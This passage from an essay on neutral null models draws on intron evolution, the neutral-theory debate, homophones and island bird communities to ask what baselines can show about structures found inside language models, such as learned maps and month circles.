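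Koonin (2016), in *Splendor and misery of adaptation*, agrees with the warning, although he says clear biological examples of spandrels are hard to find. His simpler reason for caution is that selection is often too weak to remove useless DNA. Roughly, drift determines the fate of a mutation if Nₑs is below 1, where Nₑ is the effective population size and s is the effect on fitness.

Introns, the non-coding stretches inside genes, show how this works. A cell has to cut each intron out of the RNA copy of the gene, and mutations at about 25 positions can spoil the cut. If each position mutates at rate u per generation, carrying an intron has a cost of about

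s = 25u

With u = 10⁻⁸, close to the human rate, s is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. In a population with an Nₑ of 10,000, Nₑs is 0.0025, so selection can hardly remove the intron. In bacteria with an Nₑ of a billion, Nₑs would be 2.5 even if mutations were a hundred times rarer, so selection could remove it. Animals can therefore keep introns that do nothing. Some introns do have functions, but the presence of an intron is not evidence that it has one.

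Koonin concludes that biologists should assume neutrality and claim adaptation only after refuting it. Otherwise they may spend years looking for functions that don't exist. In 2012 a large project called ENCODE announced that 80% of the human genome was functional. By Koonin's account, selection preserves only 6% to 9% of the DNA in mammals.

The Molecular Ecologist's *Is the neutral theory dead?* (2018) warns against treating an assumption of neutrality as an assumption of uselessness. If two versions of an essential gene work equally well, a change from one to the other is neutral. Similarly, chance may determine which coordinate of a network holds an outlier activation, even if the network needs the outlier.

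A baseline can even include selection, as long as it leaves out the claimed benefit. *Statistical Inference on the Mechanisms of Genome Evolution* (Lynch, 2011) argues that anyone who defends an adaptive explanation of genome structure needs a baseline hypothesis to compare it with. Lynch's own baseline treats excess DNA as slightly harmful, as in the calculation for introns, so it is not neutral. But it explains how such DNA can accumulate without being useful.

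Baselines of this kind also make predictions that can fail. Koonin describes one such prediction, that bacteria under stronger selection should have smaller genomes because selection removes everything dispensable. Instead, they tend to have more genes, apparently because the genes they pick up from other bacteria are beneficial on average.

### Why do short words have so many meanings?

Linguists have used a baseline to test the claim that ambiguity is useful. Many words, such as "bark" (a dog's sound or a tree's covering), have unrelated meanings. Short words that are easy to pronounce have the most meanings. Some linguists explain this by efficiency, since context usually makes the meaning clear and speakers can save effort by reusing these words.

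But chance would also give short words more meanings, because there are fewer of them. If a language assigns n meanings at random to K possible words, the expected number of pairs of meanings that share a word is

n(n − 1) / 2K

Suppose there are 1,000 possible short words and 100,000 possible long ones, and each group receives 500 meanings. About 125 pairs of meanings will share a short word, but only about one pair will share a long word.

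*Why do human languages have homophones?* (Trott and Bergen, 2020) compared real vocabularies with artificial ones, which were built from statistics on which sounds follow one another in each language and matched to the lengths of real words. Trott's essay *Are Neutral Models Useful?* (2021) explains that real languages had fewer homophones than the artificial ones, and that their short words had fewer meanings than expected by chance. Japanese was an exception, with no robust sign that it avoids homophones. A pattern that had looked like evidence of a pressure to reuse short words can therefore arise without one, and there might even be a pressure against reusing them.

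The second conclusion is less secure. In *On Homophony and Rényi Entropy* (2021), Pimentel, Meister and colleagues objected that the model used to generate the artificial vocabularies was inadequate. A model that follows its training words too closely will tend to generate the same words repeatedly, which would give the baseline too many homophones. With a better model, they found no clear pressure for or against homophones. Both studies undermine the claim that languages favour homophones, but whether languages appear to avoid them depends on the details of the baseline.

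Comparison with a baseline can also provide evidence for function. Trott also describes a study of English, Dutch, German and French in which real vocabularies contained more groups of similar-sounding words, such as "cat", "mat" and "bat", than artificial ones. This suggests that some advantage of similar-sounding words, perhaps in learning or speaking, outweighs the risk of confusing them.

### Has the neutral theory failed?

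A neutral model can be a useful baseline even if the neutral theory is false as a description of nature. Kern and Hahn, in *The Neutral Theory in Light of Natural Selection* (2018), argue that it is false and that its original evidence was poor. In 1968 Kimura calculated that proteins changed too fast for selection to be responsible. He assumed about 4 billion protein-coding bases in the genome, when even the largest genomes have only about 30 million. The rate of protein change also turned out to be less steady than the early data suggested.

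Kern and Hahn's main evidence for selection comes from whole genomes. In fruit flies, comparisons of variation within and between species suggest that selection drove about half of all amino acid changes. In many species, regions that rarely recombine also have less genetic variation. Selection would produce this pattern, because when it spreads or removes a mutation, it also spreads or removes the DNA nearby, and the affected stretch is longer where recombination is rare. They conclude that selection affects almost every part of every genome.

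*The importance of the Neutral Theory in 1968 and 50 years on* (Jensen, Payseur and colleagues, 2019) replies that the estimates for proteins concern a small part of the genome, less than 2% in humans. It attributes the link between recombination and variation mainly to the removal of harmful mutations, which the neutral theory always allowed for. It adds that selection on nearby DNA does not change the chance that a neutral mutation becomes fixed, so neutral differences between species still accumulate at the mutation rate.

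Part of this disagreement is about what to call the neutral theory. Kern and Hahn reject the claim that differences between species are neutral and that variation within species reflects a balance of mutation and drift. Jensen and colleagues defend a broader theory, in which populations are rarely in balance, harmful mutations are common and beneficial ones are rare. The two groups still disagree about how common beneficial changes are, but both think a simple model of drift can mislead. Kern and Hahn warn that methods that ignore selection can find migration between populations where there was none. Jensen and colleagues warn that changes in population size can look like selection, and want the null model to include those changes.

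A theory may become impossible to refute if its supporters expand it to fit every new finding. But biologists were right to expand the baseline to account for the GC content of mammals, because they had independent evidence of biased repair. The same standard can apply to networks. Researchers have good reason to include Adam's effect on token embeddings in a baseline, since it follows from the update rule and nearly disappears when they change the rule. They would have much less reason to include an optimiser bias proposed only to explain away a particular result.

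### What does a failed test show?

Kern and Hahn point out that if biologists presumed selection instead of neutrality, failing to refute it would not be evidence for it. The same applies when they presume neutrality. A weak test seldom refutes anything, so it favours whichever account the researcher presumed.

The earlier film-review example illustrates this. Probes on randomised networks averaged 67% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose that training adds 3 points, and that trained networks vary as much as randomised ones. At the usual 5% level, only scores above about 70.3% would count as significant. Trained networks would average 70%, so the test would miss the real gain 56% of the time.

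Suppose the researcher instead presumes a gain of 3 points and gives that up only if the score is below about 66.7%. If training adds nothing, the researcher would still keep this presumption 56% of the time. A score of 68% refutes neither presumption, so the researcher would keep whichever one they started with.

Lynch describes a similar problem in a test of his own hypothesis. Whitney and Garland compared related species and found no link between the strength of drift and the structure of the genome. But Lynch's theory implies a threshold population size below which excess DNA accumulates and a further reduction makes little difference. If most of the species compared lie on the same side of the threshold, the test will find almost no link even if the theory is true. Lynch's reply defends the hypothesis against this result but does not provide evidence for the hypothesis. According to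 Galtier, later comparisons of animals found the expected link between population size and genome size in some cases but not in others.

Adjustable neutral models have a further advantage. Gotelli and McGill note that ecologists often have to guess their neutral model's parameters or fit them to the data, which may bias tests towards a good fit. An implausible model can also fit well. Trott's essay describes a model in which parents copy names at random from the previous generation and occasionally invent new ones. With two parameters, it reproduces the frequencies of American baby names well. But critics observed that if parents really chose names this way, many Christians would call their sons Muhammad.

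Leroi and colleagues recommend estimating the strength of each influence instead of asking whether one of them can explain everything. Galtier describes the same shift in molecular evolution. This approach avoids presuming either account, but it requires data that the influences affect differently. Researchers could not, for example, distinguish biased repair from selection using GC content alone.

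The influences may also not be additive. Fu and colleagues' experiments on numbers tested how changes to the training text affected a probe's score. Among the changes that left the score above chance, the three largest reductions total 140 points. The score could fall by only 85 points, so these changes must have removed some of the same information, and their effects cannot be read as separate shares of the result.

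Koonin's presumption is also harder to apply to networks than to genomes. Biologists can estimate how strong selection must be to overcome drift, and so how much useless DNA to expect in a given species, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how much of a network's structure is a by-product. For networks, the presumption is therefore easier to defend as a rule about what to claim than as a belief about what is true. Researchers should not attribute a structure to a function until they have tested plausible alternatives, but they need not assume meanwhile that it has none.

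### Birds on islands

A more basic objection is that neutral baselines may contain the effect they are supposed to leave out. Ecologists argued about this for decades.

Ecologists had good reason to want baselines. Islands tend to have fewer species per genus than the mainland, and ecologists had attributed this to competition between close relatives. But as Gotelli explains, any smaller collection of species tends to have fewer species per genus. When ecologists compared islands with random collections of the same size, the islands had slightly more species per genus, the opposite of what competition would produce.

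The dispute began with Jared Diamond's 1975 study of birds in the Bismarck Archipelago, near New Guinea. Diamond argued that competition determined which species could live together on an island. In 1979 Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff replied with a null model. They reassigned species to islands at random, but kept the number of species on each island and the number of islands each species occupied the same. Many of Diamond's patterns also appeared in these random communities.

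Diamond and Gilpin, in *Examination of the "null" model of Connor and Simberloff for species co-occurrences* (1982), objected that competition might already have affected the numbers that the model held fixed. An invented example with two species and 20 islands shows how serious this can be. Suppose competition confines one species to 10 of the islands and the other to the remaining 10. If we drew 10 islands at random for each species, the chance that the two sets would share none is 1 in 184,756, so the pattern is very strong evidence that something keeps the species apart.

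But suppose the random communities must also keep the number of species on each island, which is always one. Then the two species can never share an island, so every random arrangement separates them as completely as the real one does, and the test cannot detect the competition, however strong it is. Real archipelagos have many more species, which usually makes the problem less extreme.

In 1984 Robert Colwell and David Winkler named this problem the Narcissus effect. Large islands have more species than small ones for many reasons besides competition, so dropping the totals from the null model could lead ecologists to mistake the effects of island size for interactions between species. Ecologists call the opposite error, in which a test finds structure in random data, the Jack Horner effect.

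Colwell and Winkler also warned against thinking of a null model as pure chance. In a passage that McClain (2007) quotes, they write that null-model tests compare data with "patterns generated by a particular model of the world". The island totals are a hard case because they reflect island size, which belongs in such a model, but may also reflect competition, which does not.

Gotelli recommends testing each null model on artificial data, some of it random and some with a known structure, to measure how often it gives false positives and false negatives. He also cites a review of many communities, most of which showed the kind of non-random pattern that Diamond's account implies. This only partly supports Diamond, because species that need different habitats would also tend to live on different islands.

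### Do word statistics contain the effect?

Nobody seems to have compared the island dispute with research on language models, but a similar objection applies there. Language models are trained to predict words, so much of what they have to learn is word statistics. Static embeddings come from the same kind of text, and some, such as Word2Vec's, are also produced by training. If both contain a rough map of cities, this is because people who write about cities know something about where they are. Treating static embeddings as a control without learned geography would be like treating the island totals as free of competition.

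Barenholtz's finding that static embeddings contain much of Llama-2's map therefore supports only the conclusion that much of the map requires no more than co-occurrence. Llama-2 may still have learned the map from its training text and may also use it.

The same goes for the circle of months. Word counts are enough to produce it, but a network has to learn those counts from text and may then use the circle in calculations. Conversely, a network can use structure that it did not learn, such as the token information that random layers preserve.

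Defenders of the word-statistics baseline can reply that it need only be neutral about the claim at issue. Trott gives this answer about homophones. Trott's artificial vocabularies assume a great deal about a language's sounds and word lengths, but they include no pressure for or against homophones. Similarly, averaged static vectors contain learned geography but cannot follow a description that puts a town with a Spanish name in Norway. They are therefore a fair baseline for testing whether a model keeps track of described locations, but not for testing whether it has learned any geography.

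This is a good reply when the claim is about an ability that the baseline clearly lacks. It is weaker when the ability may have affected the statistics used to build the baseline. For example, if people's avoidance of homophones had led a language to permit more combinations of sounds, artificial vocabularies based on those combinations would also have fewer homophones. The comparison would then underestimate the pressure against homophones.

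Researchers could use Gotelli's method to look for this problem in language models. They could train a small model on artificial text about invented towns, including questions that a model can answer only by comparing the towns' positions. They would then intervene on the model to confirm that it uses an internal map. If static embeddings fitted to the same text gave an equally good map, that would show that the comparison can miss a map that a model uses. A match between static embeddings and a real language model would then be no reason to doubt that the language model uses its map.

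### One claim and three baselines

Suppose someone claims that a language model has learned the order of the months because the order helps it calculate dates. A researcher scores how closely the months lie on a circle in the right order, where 1 is a perfect circle, and compares the model with three baselines. The scores are invented.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained language model | 0.90 |
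| Randomised network | 0.10 |
| Static embeddings from the same text | 0.80 |
| Model trained on the text without date calculations | 0.89 |

The randomised network is the right baseline for testing one part of the claim, that the model learned the order. The large difference in score supports that part, provided that the score varies little between randomised networks. This comparison alone does not show that date calculation accounts for the whole difference.

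The static embeddings show that simple word associations could account for most of the circle. They would be the right baseline for the claim that the model's representation of the calendar goes beyond such associations. The evidence for that claim would be a difference of only 0.10. Someone who used no other baseline might wrongly conclude that the model had learned nothing.

Only the comparison with the model trained without date calculations tests whether the circle formed because it helps with dates. That model has the same architecture and optimiser as the original, and its text still contains the seasonal words. Its circle is almost as good as the original's, so helping with dates does not explain why the circle formed. The original model might still use its circle to calculate dates. To find out, the researcher would have to alter the circle and see whether the model's answers about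 dates change.
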